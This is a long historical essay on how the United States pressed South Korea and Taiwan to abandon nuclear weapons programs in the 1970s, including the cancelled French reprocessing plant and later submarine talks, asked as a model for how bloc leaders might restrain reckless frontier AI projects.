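# How bloc leaders have restrained allies' dangerous programs, and whether the same could work for frontier AI

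## Alliances, bomb programs and the question about AI

During the Cold War the United States promised to defend dozens of other countries, and several of them tried to build nuclear weapons anyway. South Korea and Taiwan are the clearest cases. Both had defence treaties with Washington, sought the means to make bomb material in the 1970s, and gave way under American pressure, though not all at once. France went ahead and built its bomb. The questions are why states with a superpower behind them wanted the bomb at all, and how the United States, which could hardly attack them, got some of them to stop.

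In *Atomic Assurance*, the political scientist Alexander Lanoszka (2018) counts about thirty states that at least considered getting nuclear weapons after 1945. Over half were aligned with the United States, while only three (China, North Korea and Romania) had defensive alliances with the Soviet Union. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because "aligned" is looser than "allied". Lanoszka's table also lists states that were aligned without a treaty, including Israel, Pakistan and South Africa with Washington, and Iraq and Libya with Moscow. But a cleaner comparison, between the two European alliances, also shows a gap. By the 1970s, five of fourteen NATO allies had at least considered the bomb, compared with one of the seven members of the Warsaw Pact.

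"Considered" can mean anything from talk among ministers to a secret weapons program, and Lanoszka warns that scholars disagree about where exploring ends and pursuing begins. Most of the American-aligned states on the list never built a weapon, the exceptions being Britain, France, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Washington's share of the credit for the others' restraint is disputed, and Lanoszka thinks many accounts give it too much.

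The same kind of restraint might matter for artificial intelligence. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Building them takes large amounts of compute, the processing power, mainly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI systems. An AI project is reckless, in the sense used here, if it poses a serious risk to other states because its builder skips precautions that a careful developer would take. If the states developing AI formed two blocs, each aligned behind one leading power, each leader might be able to stop a reckless project in a member state, much as Washington stopped bomb programs in Seoul and Taipei. In a world of many independent AI powers, none would be able to stop the others' projects in this way. The question is whether a bloc leader could really restrain its members' AI projects, and whether that would make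 a world of two AI blocs safer than a world of many AI powers.

### What a patron offers, and what each side fears

A patron is a powerful state that protects a weaker one and supplies it with arms, money or technology. The main part of the arrangement is usually a security guarantee, a promise to defend the ally, sometimes with nuclear weapons. *High, Dry and Allied* (Rubin, 2026) recounts that scholars have long described such unequal alliances as a trade in which the patron provides military protection and gets influence over the ally's policies. That influence is the basis of bloc discipline, a leading power's ability to make members give up things it thinks dangerous.

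The written promise tends to be vague. NATO's Article 5 commits each member to help an ally under attack by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which leaves much to the helper's discretion, and no court can enforce even that. So allies look for other evidence that the patron will defend them. Lanoszka argues that they care most about conventional troops, preferably on their own soil. Troops in the line of fire make it hard for the patron to stay out. Asked before the First World War how many British soldiers France needed, the French general Ferdinand Foch answered that one would do, and that the French would make sure he got killed. Troops can also deter an attack by making the enemy expect to lose on the battlefield, whatever it believes about nuclear retaliation. A purely nuclear guarantee depends on the patron's willingness to start a nuclear war for another country, which became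 harder to believe in once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities in reply.

The nuclear part of a security guarantee may do little to reassure an ally, as an exchange in Seoul in 1977 shows. According to an American embassy cable cited by Lanoszka, a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested that Washington could prevent a South Korean bomb by extending to South Korea the "nuclear umbrella" it already held over Japan. This baffled the American ambassador, because South Korea already had a treaty with the United States and American nuclear weapons on its territory. But President Carter had campaigned on withdrawing all American ground troops, and the nuclear guarantee evidently seemed weaker if they left.

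*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) gives the standard account of what goes wrong between allies. Its two key terms are abandonment and entrapment, which Snyder credits to an earlier book by Michael Mandelbaum. Abandonment is a patron's failure to defend its ally, or the ally's fear of it. Entrapment happens when an ally draws its patron into a conflict the patron does not want. The remedy for one makes the other worse. According to *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026), firm support calms an ally's fear of abandonment but may embolden it to take risks that the patron would bear. Holding the ally back lowers the chance of an unwanted war but makes the ally doubt that the patron will protect it. Weaker states usually worry more about abandonment and stronger ones more about entrapment, though Peh and colleagues add that a weak state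 can fear both. In the late 1950s Japan, which hosted American bases, worried about being dragged into an American war with China or the Soviet Union.

Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021) reviewed the research for RAND, an American policy institute, in *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* They found that scholars had not identified any war that the United States fought because its commitment had emboldened a reckless ally. They did find a milder effect, in which the United States became involved in conflicts partly because it wanted to protect its reputation or had come to treat allies' interests as its own. This contributed to its involvement in the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya and in two confrontations in the Taiwan Strait. In one of these, in 1958, China shelled the Taiwanese-held islands of Quemoy and Matsu and threatened to invade. Washington had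 kept its commitments vague to avoid a conflict provoked by Taipei, and The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* treats the crisis as proof that vagueness has limits. Caution may also help explain why scholars have found no wars of entrapment, since American officials wrote conditions into treaties with allies they thought risky. Whether or not entrapment is common, the fear of it is enough for the dilemma to shape what patrons do.

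With nuclear weapons, an ally that fears abandonment has a reason to want its own bomb, yet the patron's most obvious threat against such an ally is to withdraw protection. In July 1974 the American embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that most senior South Korean defence planners wanted an eventual nuclear capability, and it cited growing doubts there about how long American commitments would last (cable in Burr 2017, *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, a collection of declassified documents). Snyder describes restraining an ally as the mirror image of deterring an enemy, because the patron threatens to withhold force rather than use it. He adds that a weak, ambiguous commitment gives the patron more bargaining power over the ally, while a firm and explicit one works better against the enemy. Lanoszka questions why a threat of abandonment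 would end a bomb program that fear of abandonment started. A possible reply is that the threat is conditional, so the ally can keep its patron by giving up the bomb. Lanoszka doubts that this is enough, because a patron that makes even a conditional threat shows that it is prepared to leave.

Snyder also argued that the dilemma is milder in a bipolar world, with two great powers, than in a multipolar one, with several. Before 1914 the European powers needed each other about equally, so none could press a partner hard without risking the alliance. In the Cold War, Western Europe relied on the United States for its defence, while the United States needed Western Europe only indirectly, to contain Soviet power. This unequal dependence gives a bloc leader more room to press its allies. It is the main theoretical reason to think that two blocs might restrain their members better than several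 looser groupings would. But Snyder was writing about Europe, mostly NATO, and he noted that bipolar alliances elsewhere, which include those with South Korea and Taiwan, had somewhat different dynamics.

### Why a friend's bomb is unwelcome

A patron may object to an ally's bomb program even though a nuclear-armed ally could defend itself and would cost less to protect. One reason is that the bomb could give the ally more influence within the bloc, which would weaken the patron's hold over it. A confidential American government paper of the 1960s, now online from the LBJ Presidential Library (2025), listed six arguments that foreign governments found for building nuclear weapons. They included national pride, insurance in case collective security arrangements failed, and influence over the superpowers, which the paper equated with a better position inside the state's own bloc.

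American officials worked out the rest of the case after China's first nuclear test in October 1964. President Johnson asked a group under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, to study how to stop the spread of the bomb. In January 1965 the group, formally the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, concluded that new nuclear arsenals would threaten American security even in the hands of friendly countries. They would complicate the balance between the United States and the Soviet Union, alarm the new nuclear states' neighbours and reduce American influence. Pressure would grow at home to retreat into isolation, because every commitment abroad would risk drawing the country into a nuclear war. Friendly countries might also become hostile while they still had the weapons, and could one day aim some of them at American cities.

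The committee considered the best opposing argument, that an Indian or Japanese bomb might usefully offset China's. It rejected this argument because it expected Pakistan, Israel and Egypt to follow, and then probably West Germany and other European states. The forecast was only partly right. India and Pakistan tested weapons and Israel built them, but Japan and West Germany did neither. This could mean that the fear was exaggerated or that the policy worked, and the forecast alone is not enough to tell which.

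Officials in Washington also disagreed. The national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned Johnson that Secretary of State Dean Rusk had "real doubts" about the recommendations, so there would be no public discussion of the report for the time being, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. Among other things, the committee wanted the State, Treasury and Commerce departments to prepare economic restrictions severe enough to reverse another country's decision to build the bomb. Lanoszka argues that American interest in using such tools varied with other aims. A patron that badly needs an ally's help, or is trying to cut its own costs abroad, is less willing to confront that ally over reactors.

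### Two routes to the bomb, and one revealing purchase

A nuclear weapon needs a small amount of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The US National Academies note that efforts to stop the spread of the bomb have concentrated on controlling these materials.

The uranium route starts from ore, in which only 0.72 percent of the uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235. Fuel for ordinary power reactors contains three to five percent, and weapon-grade uranium usually contains more than 90 percent, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit. The same technology can produce both, so an enrichment plant worries other governments even when its owner only wants reactor fuel.

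The plutonium route to a bomb starts in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel captures neutrons and turns, in a few steps, into plutonium-239. At this stage the plutonium can't be used in a weapon, because it is inside spent fuel rods with other, intensely radioactive by-products. To extract it, operators dissolve the rods in nitric acid and separate the plutonium chemically, a process called reprocessing, as the Carnegie Endowment's *A Plutonium Primer* (2004) explains. The first nuclear explosion, in July 1945, used 6 kilograms of plutonium. For its inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assumes that 8 kilograms is enough for a simple weapon, according to *Banning Plutonium Separation* (von Hippel and Takubo, 2022), which adds that plutonium from ordinary power-reactor fuel will also explode.

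This is why buying a reprocessing plant is a warning sign. A country that buys a power reactor may want only electricity, but a reprocessing plant turns the reactor's waste into bomb material. In the mid-1970s South Korea wanted to buy a small reprocessing plant from France, and the South Korean ambassador in Washington argued that it was too small to matter for weapons. The State Department estimated that the plant could have produced 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted running, which Burr equates to about three Nagasaki-type bombs.

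Such a purchase still did not prove that a government intended to build a bomb. In the 1960s and 1970s many engineers expected the world to run short of cheap uranium and switch to breeder reactors, which would burn plutonium and make more of it than they used. The American government had promoted civilian plutonium programs around the world. Then in 1974 India exploded a device using plutonium it had separated for its breeder program, and officials began to view similar projects elsewhere with more suspicion. Von Hippel and Takubo list Brazil, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, all under military governments at the time, as states that turned out to be following the same path. A country with few reactors and no breeder had little immediate use for separated plutonium, but its government could say that it was planning ahead, and might even partly mean it. Building the ability to make a bomb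 quickly without deciding to make one is known as hedging, and from outside it looks much like the early stages of a weapons program.

### What the treaty and the inspectors require

Washington and Moscow both worked to bring about the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which set legal rules on these matters. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had tested a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Article I, in the text published by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, bars those states from handing nuclear weapons to anyone or helping a non-nuclear state to make them. Under Article II, every other member undertakes not to make or acquire nuclear weapons or "other nuclear explosive devices", a phrase that also rules out explosions said to be peaceful, like India's. Article III requires the non-nuclear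 members to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the IAEA uses to try to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons.

The treaty bans nuclear weapons but permits most of the steps toward building them. Members may enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel as long as the IAEA can inspect the work. Von Hippel and Takubo estimate that Japan, a member in good standing, has enough separated plutonium at home for more than a thousand warheads. Inspectors can raise an alarm but cannot shut a plant down, and a member can leave the treaty, as North Korea did in 2003. Controls were even weaker in the early 1970s. South Korea signed the treaty in 1968 but did not ratify it until 1975. Nuclear exporters had no common safeguards rules for sales of sensitive equipment until that autumn, and by then France had already agreed to sell South Korea a reprocessing plant.

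## South Korea's bomb program and how Washington stopped it

South Korea wanted the French plant for a secret weapons program. Burr cites the historian Se Young Jang, who identified an American decision to withdraw troops as a major catalyst of President Park Chung Hee's turn to the bomb. In early 1970 the Nixon administration decided to pull an army division out of South Korea, about 20,000 of the 63,000 American soldiers there. Park, a general who had ruled since the early 1960s, objected strongly but could not change the decision. He already doubted Washington's resolve because it had reacted cautiously in January 1968, when North Korean commandos raided his official residence, the Blue House, and North Korea seized an American intelligence ship, the USS *Pueblo*, days later.

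In *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, Hayes and Moon (2011) rank Nixon's 1971 opening to China first among Park's reasons for seeking the bomb. Nixon had not consulted Seoul, and Park worried that the great powers would sacrifice South Korea's interests as they accommodated each other. On either account, Park feared abandonment, and American officials gave him some reason to. In February 1973 Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, told the South Korean foreign minister that his country should build up its military and rely on itself.

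### Project 890

The Agency for Defense Development, the defence ministry's research arm, ran the weapons program under the code name Project 890. Burr places its start in the early 1970s, while Hayes and Moon, drawing on a June 1978 CIA study, say Park authorised it in late 1974. The difference depends mostly on what counts as a program. One physicist, helped by an explosives technician, had worked on a bomb design since 1972. Park approved a proper design effort in December 1974, and by 1975 separate teams were working on missiles, nuclear warheads and chemical warheads.

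The CIA's analysts were unimpressed by the program. The nuclear warhead group, about fifty scientists and technicians, "suffered from internal squabbling and technical incompetence" and had apparently made little progress. The missile team had more than 250 people by mid-1976. It was trying to turn the Nike-Hercules, an American missile already in South Korea, into a weapon with a range of 350 kilometres, but had no prototype by the end of that year. Nobody had written a study of whether South Korea should build nuclear weapons or how it might use them, or worked out who would control them. Park refused to delegate oversight of the program, and the defence researchers exaggerated their abilities to get a bigger budget.

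It isn't clear how far Park meant to go. Kissinger's aides reported in November 1974 that Park had told South Korean journalists he had ordered scientists to build bombs by 1977. The CIA concluded in 1978 that he had decided only to acquire the capacity to build them, as a precaution that carried a tolerable risk. That would make Project 890 a hedge. The CIA's reading is probably the better one because it had more evidence by then, although designing a warhead to fit a particular missile goes further than most hedging.

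Park's staff also thought that the United States would oppose a South Korean program at first but eventually tolerate it. They based this on the example of Israel, which kept receiving American military aid while Washington suspected it of developing nuclear weapons.

### Buying the plant and getting caught

The warhead team needed plutonium. According to *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024), South Korea needed American consent to reprocess fuel from American-supplied reactors, so it looked elsewhere for both technology and fuel. In January 1972 it approached two American companies and a Japanese one about reprocessing, and Washington objected. In May it turned to France, which had its own bomb and had stayed out of the NPT. The two sides exchanged a memorandum of understanding in October 1974, and on 12 April 1975 South Korea signed a contract for a reprocessing plant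 with a French engineering firm, Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles (SGN).

South Korea negotiated with Canada for two reactors to supply the fuel. One was a CANDU power reactor, which runs on natural uranium and so needs no enriched uranium from the United States. American officials disliked the CANDU because its spent fuel rods are easier to divert than those of an ordinary power reactor. The other was an NRX research reactor, the type that had made the plutonium for India's nuclear explosion in May 1974.

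These purchases gave the program away. By the autumn of 1974 American diplomats and intelligence officers were piecing them together, and in November Kissinger's aides warned him that South Korea could have a bomb by 1980 if it violated safeguards. Around the same time a French diplomat confirmed to an American official that France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. But in a January 1975 study, several American intelligence agencies estimated that South Korea could have nuclear weapons, and missiles to carry them, within ten years.

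Burr's documents show that the American campaign to stop South Korea's bomb program was under way by March 1975. That month the State Department told its embassy in Seoul that it meant to inhibit any South Korean effort to build a nuclear explosive or a delivery system. It would keep sensitive technology away from Seoul, press the government to ratify the NPT and watch its nuclear work more closely. The ambassador, Richard Sneider, wanted to be blunter and recommended a "direct, early, and firm" approach. Choi and Lee trace the heavy American pressure to a later event, Park's June interview with *The Washington Post*, which did cause alarm. Park said that South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear capability if it lost the American nuclear umbrella.

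### Cutting off the fuel

The State Department planned to first establish its legal rights and talk to the other suppliers, and only then ask Seoul to cancel the plant.

Canada had the most effect in the first phase. It ended the talks about the NRX reactor at Washington's request, and it made ratification of the NPT a condition of selling the CANDU. South Korea's intelligence service and defence ministry had opposed ratification. The National Assembly approved the treaty in March 1975 and the government completed ratification in April, so sources give either month as the date. A Canadian diplomat told the American embassy that Park had agreed to ratify largely because of Canada's pressure over the reactor sale.

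Ratification put South Korea's nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, which would have made it hard to produce plutonium unnoticed. Burr points out that South Korea would have had to renounce the treaty before taking the last steps to a weapon, and that this would have set off a crisis with Washington and in the region. But the treaty did not stop the purchase of the French plant. The IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement for the plant in September 1975, which gave Seoul a good legal argument for going ahead.

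In June 1975 Washington sent Seoul a note interpreting the two countries' nuclear agreement as giving the United States the right to forbid reprocessing of spent fuel from American-supplied reactors. Choi and Lee treat this right as well established, dating from a 1956 agreement, but Kissinger's own staff called the reading "our tortured interpretation". South Korea still accepted it within weeks, and gave Canada similar assurances about fuel from the CANDU reactor. This left South Korea with a contract for a reprocessing plant but almost no fuel it could reprocess without breaking its word.

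Kissinger, by now secretary of state, had still not decided whether to oppose the plant itself. In a memorandum of July 1975, two members of his National Security Council staff, Jan Lodal and David Elliott, suggested that he could wait, since a South Korea with no fuel to reprocess might drop the project without further pressure. In a revised version they warned that if Washington relied on Seoul's promises, some members of Congress would see them as mere paper assurances, and South Korea's neighbours would read construction of the plant as serious work towards a bomb.

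They also doubted that any success would last. South Korea would still have reasons to want a bomb, and it could go to another supplier or eventually build its own plant. Some officials feared that a confrontation would put too much pressure on an ally that already felt insecure. In a paper now at the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the State Department replied that the plant itself could damage the alliance by weakening American support for defending South Korea. Kissinger then approved a direct request that South Korea cancel the plant.

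### Two refusals

The main threat behind the request was that South Korea would not get a loan it was counting on to buy its second American power reactor, Kori II. The loan was to come from the Export-Import Bank, the American government's export lender, and a National Security Archive document puts the credits at $249 million. Committees in Congress had told the administration that the loan had little chance unless Seoul gave up the French plant. Sneider could therefore warn the South Koreans about what Congress would do, which was probably easier than threatening an ally on the administration's behalf. He could also offer American support for a multinational reprocessing plant in East Asia, if other countries in the region agreed there was a commercial need for one.

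Neither the threat nor the offer worked at first. On 8 September 1975 the acting foreign minister, Lho Shing-yong, rejected the request, saying that the plant was only for study and research and that South Korea could not break the contract without losing credibility with France. Sneider answered that Seoul was risking both the loan and future American support for its nuclear energy program. Scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute were resentful and questioned whether the United States could shut their country out of a legitimate part of the nuclear power business.

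The South Koreans complained most about Japan. Tokyo was buying a much larger reprocessing plant from France and had not yet ratified the NPT, and Washington had raised no objection. American officials replied that Japan had a far bigger nuclear industry and had made its plans years earlier, when the economics of reprocessing looked better. Sneider added that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the fortified strip between the two Koreas, and that Washington had to consider how China, the Soviet Union and North Korea would react. These were real differences, but Sneider reported that the unequal treatment "clearly sticks in Korea's craw". The South Koreans took it to mean that Washington trusted Japan more than them.

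In October Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll tried again with the South Korean ambassador in Washington, Hahm Pyong Choon. Hahm called Ingersoll's estimate of how much plutonium the plant could produce "devastating" and conceded that Seoul might have to cancel if Washington insisted. Another American official had already said that opening the plant to IAEA and American inspectors would not solve the problem, because the worry was having a plutonium facility in South Korea at all. But later that month Lho told Sneider that the government had decided it would be impossible to cancel "at this stage".

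By November some of Kissinger's advisers saw an "element of bluff" in Seoul's position and wanted to keep up the pressure. They also prepared a fallback that would let Park save face by accepting a moratorium on the plant. On 2 December, while in China with President Ford, Kissinger chose stronger opposition and left the moratorium for later. Sneider was to approach the prime minister first and then, if necessary, Park himself.

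### France lets the contract lapse

Before Kissinger's decision, France had told American officials that it would not mind losing the sale if somebody reimbursed Saint-Gobain for the $4 million it had already spent. A French representative remarked that there was not much money in reprocessing sales anyway. Lodal and Elliott could not find a way to pay. Congress would see a direct payment as buying France off, and Seoul was already unhappy about cuts in American military aid. But if Washington did nothing about the cost, France might stop cooperating in the talks among nuclear exporters.

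Choi and Lee argue that politics mattered more to France than money. The French atomic energy commission, where followers of Charles de Gaulle were strong, wanted to sell nuclear technology abroad and keep its independence from Washington. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, elected in May 1974, wanted better relations with the United States and American help with French missiles. But the Gaullists in his government would attack him if he cancelled a signed contract at Washington's request. He therefore delayed his approval and asked President Ford to get South Korea to cancel. Seoul could refuse Washington as long as the commission stood by the deal. The three governments' bilateral talks were now holding each other up.

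On this account, the solution depended on France. Ford had approved further help with French ballistic missiles in June 1975, though Congress still had to clear it, and that autumn France asked again for missile technology and for a powerful American computer. France also agreed with the other exporters to show restraint in selling reprocessing plants. American officials were careful not to look like France's commercial rivals. In a cable, Kissinger told Sneider that France was welcome to sell South Korea reactors and other less sensitive equipment (US Department of State's *State Department telegram 299089*).

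In mid-December SGN told a South Korean official that the project had stalled because Giscard was withholding authorisation. He was not convinced that Seoul's purposes were entirely peaceful. South Korea sent more assurances, but France kept delaying. Canada had also put off signing its nuclear cooperation agreement with Seoul and was making the CANDU sale depend on what happened to the French plant.

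South Korea gave way in January 1976. On the 14th, Sneider reported progress towards a cancellation (US Department of State, 1976), and by the end of the month Seoul had ended the contract. Kissinger later agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow", according to HNN's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

Choi and Lee explain why South Korea held out for months against the United States, a patron it depended on. It had another supplier, France, which an account of Washington and Seoul alone would leave out. But their evidence that American missile aid changed Giscard's mind rests mostly on timing, and he had been wary of the sale from the start. He may have needed political cover at home more than persuasion.

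### Suspension, relapse and the disclosures of 2004

Project 890 continued after the loss of the plant, with missile and warhead research going on through most of 1976. The researchers also got round some American controls. When Washington objected to the sale of a rocket propellant plant from California, the Agency for Defense Development bought the manufacturing technology from a French company. But under American pressure, the agency agreed to limit its missiles to a range of 180 kilometres, about half of what it had planned.

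Park suspended the whole program in December 1976. By then American officials had told his ministers and senior staff directly that it threatened the alliance, and the American military had delivered a threat to cut off support for South Korea's nuclear power program. A group of South Korean officials, including some from the foreign ministry, the planning board and the electricity company, had also turned against Project 890 because of the danger to the alliance. The CIA thought it was also easier for Park to stop because the researchers had performed poorly and South Korea had no immediate need for a bomb.

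A month later Jimmy Carter became president, and within a week he ordered a plan to withdraw American nuclear weapons from South Korea along with the ground troops. From May 1977 officials and newspapers in Seoul talked openly about a South Korean bomb. The CIA found no sign of a real debate inside the government or of new weapons research, and interpreted the talk as a way to reassure the public and press Carter to reconsider. In September 1977, however, the missile engineers got permission to resume work, and they began test flights in April 1978.

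The rest of the program stayed mostly shut down. In June 1978 the CIA found no evidence of bomb design, of stockpiled plutonium or enriched uranium, or of attempts to acquire a reprocessing plant. The former warhead designers were working on conventional high explosives, work that would have been useful if the program had restarted. South Korea had also bought laser equipment that could have been the start of a small uranium enrichment effort. The CIA judged that Seoul tolerated this kind of research because it kept the option open without committing the country to anything.

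Carter withdrew only about 1,500 troops before he reversed the policy in 1979. Park was assassinated that October. His successor, General Chun Doo-hwan, took power in a coup and badly wanted recognition from the incoming Reagan administration. In 1981 Chun cut back the nuclear research institute and scrapped the remaining weapons and missile programs. Hayes and Moon see this as one of the concessions he made in return for American support for his dictatorship.

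South Korean scientists carried out undeclared nuclear experiments even after Chun's supposed clean-up in 1981. In 2004 South Korea disclosed to the IAEA that some had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and that others had used lasers in 2000 to enrich about a fifth of a gram of uranium. The government said it had not authorised the work. The quantities were far too small for a weapon, and the IAEA's director general said they were not significant, but he called the failures to report the experiments a matter of serious concern. Neither American monitoring nor IAEA inspections had brought the plutonium experiment to light for two decades.

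### Why Park gave way

Most historians agree that American policy was decisive, but they disagree about which part of it worked. Some credit coercion, because South Korea depended on the United States for its defence, for reactors and for the loans to buy them. The political scientist Etel Solingen adds that South Korea's economy relied on a world market led by the United States, so the harm from building a bomb would have outweighed the benefit. The sequence of events partly supports this view. In September and October 1975 Washington threatened to withhold a reactor loan, and Seoul refused to give up the plant. After the threats widened and France and Canada joined in, Seoul gave up the plant and later the program.

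Hayes and Moon write that Park backed off primarily because the United States demonstrated its commitment in 1975 and 1976, although they also describe immense American pressure. When Defense Secretary James Schlesinger met Park in Seoul on 27 August 1975, the two agreed that Seoul was more vulnerable to nuclear attack than Pyongyang, and that their forces could cope with a North Korean invasion without nuclear weapons. American commanders had also revised their war plan that year to attack northwards and win quickly.

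The United States gave a more dramatic demonstration in August 1976, after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers who were overseeing the trimming of a poplar tree in the border zone. It put its forces on high alert, sent warships and flew B-52 bombers towards the North while troops cut the tree down. The response was bigger than Park had expected.

Reassurance fits the later events better than the earlier ones. Lho refused to cancel the French contract twelve days after Schlesinger's visit, so the visit alone cannot have been enough. But the suspension of December 1976 came four months after the show of force, and missile work resumed once Carter had begun to plan a withdrawal. American troops also seem to have mattered more to Seoul than American nuclear weapons did, since South Korea did not restart its program when the United States removed those weapons in 1991 but left conventional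 forces in place.

A third group of scholars thinks that Park was bargaining. Choi (2014), in *The first nuclear crisis in the Korean Peninsula, 1975–76*, argues that the leadership used its young nuclear program as leverage against Washington. Choi and Lee add that Park was willing to stop if he got enough in return, and that he worked with the French atomic energy commission to get more. Park's interview in June, which tied a South Korean bomb to the loss of the American umbrella, looks like an opening bid. Hahm's remark in October that cancellation "might be necessary" suggests that Seoul was at least considering terms.

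If this was a bargain, South Korea got little nuclear technology from it. After the cancellation, the two governments held working-level talks in February and June 1976 about further nuclear assistance, but they did not revise their nuclear agreement. The security commitment would have been the bigger gain, but Park might have received it anyway. Bargaining also doesn't explain why he kept a warhead team secret, since a program can only be used as leverage if the other side knows about it. The bargaining explanation fits 1977 much better, when South Koreans discussed the bomb in public while the CIA could find no new work on one.

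The evidence will probably not settle Park's motives. His papers may not have survived his assassination, Burr notes, and parts of the American record, including some of the discussion between Schlesinger and Park, were still classified in 2017. The lasting effects are clearer. The missile work stopped and restarted depending on how safe Seoul felt. South Korea never revived the reprocessing plant, even when Carter's plans gave Park his strongest reason to want it. By then no supplier would sell him one, and the United States and Canada could each veto reprocessing of the fuel they supplied. Lodal and Elliott were right that the motive would survive, but they underestimated how long South Korea would go without the means to act on it.

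### Submarines and enrichment since 2023

South Korea today has a large nuclear industry and could build a bomb far more easily than in Park's time. In 2016 a South Korean newspaper estimated that it would take about eighteen months. North Korea has had nuclear weapons since the 2000s, and in January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said South Korea might need its own if the threat grew worse.

Washington responded that April by reassuring South Korea. In the Washington Declaration, the United States promised to consult South Korea more closely about the possible use of American nuclear weapons in its defence, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. The declaration also set up a Nuclear Consultative Group, in which officials from both countries discuss nuclear deterrence. Its seventh meeting is due in Washington on 7 and 8 December 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea,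 US to hold strategic talks on N.K. nuclear deterrence* (2026).

The Trump administration has gone further and offered some of the technology that Ford's officials tried to keep from South Korea. In a joint fact sheet in November 2025, it backed South Korean nuclear-powered submarines and a path towards civilian uranium enrichment and reprocessing. The fact sheet also covered tariff concessions and $350 billion of South Korean investment. The two countries had already loosened some restrictions when they renewed their nuclear agreement in 2015. Choi and Lee say the 2015 terms allowed reprocessing and enrichment up to 20 percent, but South Korea was still negotiating for access to both a decade later.

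Nuclear-powered submarines need not carry nuclear weapons, but they run on enriched uranium, and South Korea wants the United States to supply it. On 6 November 2026, South Korea's defence procurement agency approved a plan to start the submarine program in 2027 and put the first boat into service in the late 2030s (Bahk 2026, *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval*). Seoul has not yet secured the fuel. It hopes to avoid reopening the main nuclear agreement by making a separate one under the part of American law that covers military nuclear cooperation. The precedent is Australia's submarine deal with Washington and London. South Korean analysts expect closer scrutiny from Congress after the Democrats won both chambers in November.

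Formal negotiations opened in Seoul in June 2026 (Park Ji-won, 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines as Seoul steps up peninsula defense*) and soon stalled. Ji (2026), in *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*, writes that the security and investment promises do not legally depend on each other. South Korea's National Security Office acknowledges that delays in the investment projects have nonetheless held up the security talks. Progress on submarine fuel and enrichment now depends partly on how quickly South Korea invests in American industry, whereas in 1975 Washington threatened to withhold reactor finance to stop a bomb program.

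But the old concern has not gone away. In June Eliot Kang, a former US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, warned that South Korean talk about nuclear arms could complicate the submarine negotiations (Lee, 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*). By 4 December the negotiations were still stuck. The United States was also limiting the intelligence it shared with Seoul, apparently because it suspected a South Korean minister of publicly disclosing some of it (Park, 2026, *Kim-Trump talks remain possible, top envoy to US says*).

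## Taiwan's bomb program, stopped twice

Taiwan began working towards a bomb several years before South Korea did and kept going for longer. American officials forced a halt in 1977 and closed down a second, more advanced effort in 1988. Because Taipei depended so heavily on Washington, the Americans were able to send their own inspectors into Taiwanese laboratories repeatedly between those dates, though the inspectors still missed a good deal.

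After losing the mainland to the communists in 1949, Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists governed only Taiwan and some small islands. They had an American defence treaty and, from 1958, American nuclear cruise missiles on the island, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2021). In October 1964, China tested its first nuclear bomb. Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan's Nuclear History* says Chiang reportedly moved a bomb project from research to active development while people in Taipei doubted that American weapons would deter a nuclear attack on the island.

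### A rejected plan and a Canadian reactor

The project belonged to the Chungshan Institute, a military research centre. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the government set up the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER) in 1965 inside the Chungshan Institute's security perimeter, about 43 kilometres southwest of Taipei. INER was officially civilian, but the military controlled it.

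Washington heard about the project early. In June 1966 Hsu Cho-yun, a well-connected history professor, told the American embassy that Chiang was its driving force and was pressing on although a deputy defence minister thought it impractical. *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976* (Burr, 1999) includes the embassy's report. Two months earlier, an IAEA team had come to advise on two power reactors, and an official of Taiwan's power company asked it to find a site for another reactor. The team's American member went to the embassy when he realised that the request came from the military.

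The defence ministry wanted a reactor, a plant to separate plutonium and a plant to make heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. Each would cost $20 million to $40 million, and the ministry asked for $12 million a year over twelve years. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Footnote to the History of Our Country's Nuclear Energy Policies*, an account by the physicist Wu Ta-you, Chiang's science adviser, gives these figures. The West German company Siemens was to supply the reactor. The American embassy in Taipei wanted to block the sale, but the State Department decided that it could not do so in good faith if the reactor came with IAEA safeguards. Wu stopped the plan in 1967 by persuading Chiang that it cost too much and was bound to lead to a confrontation with the United States. Some in the military later called him a traitor, according to the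 institute's *Taiwan’s Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997).

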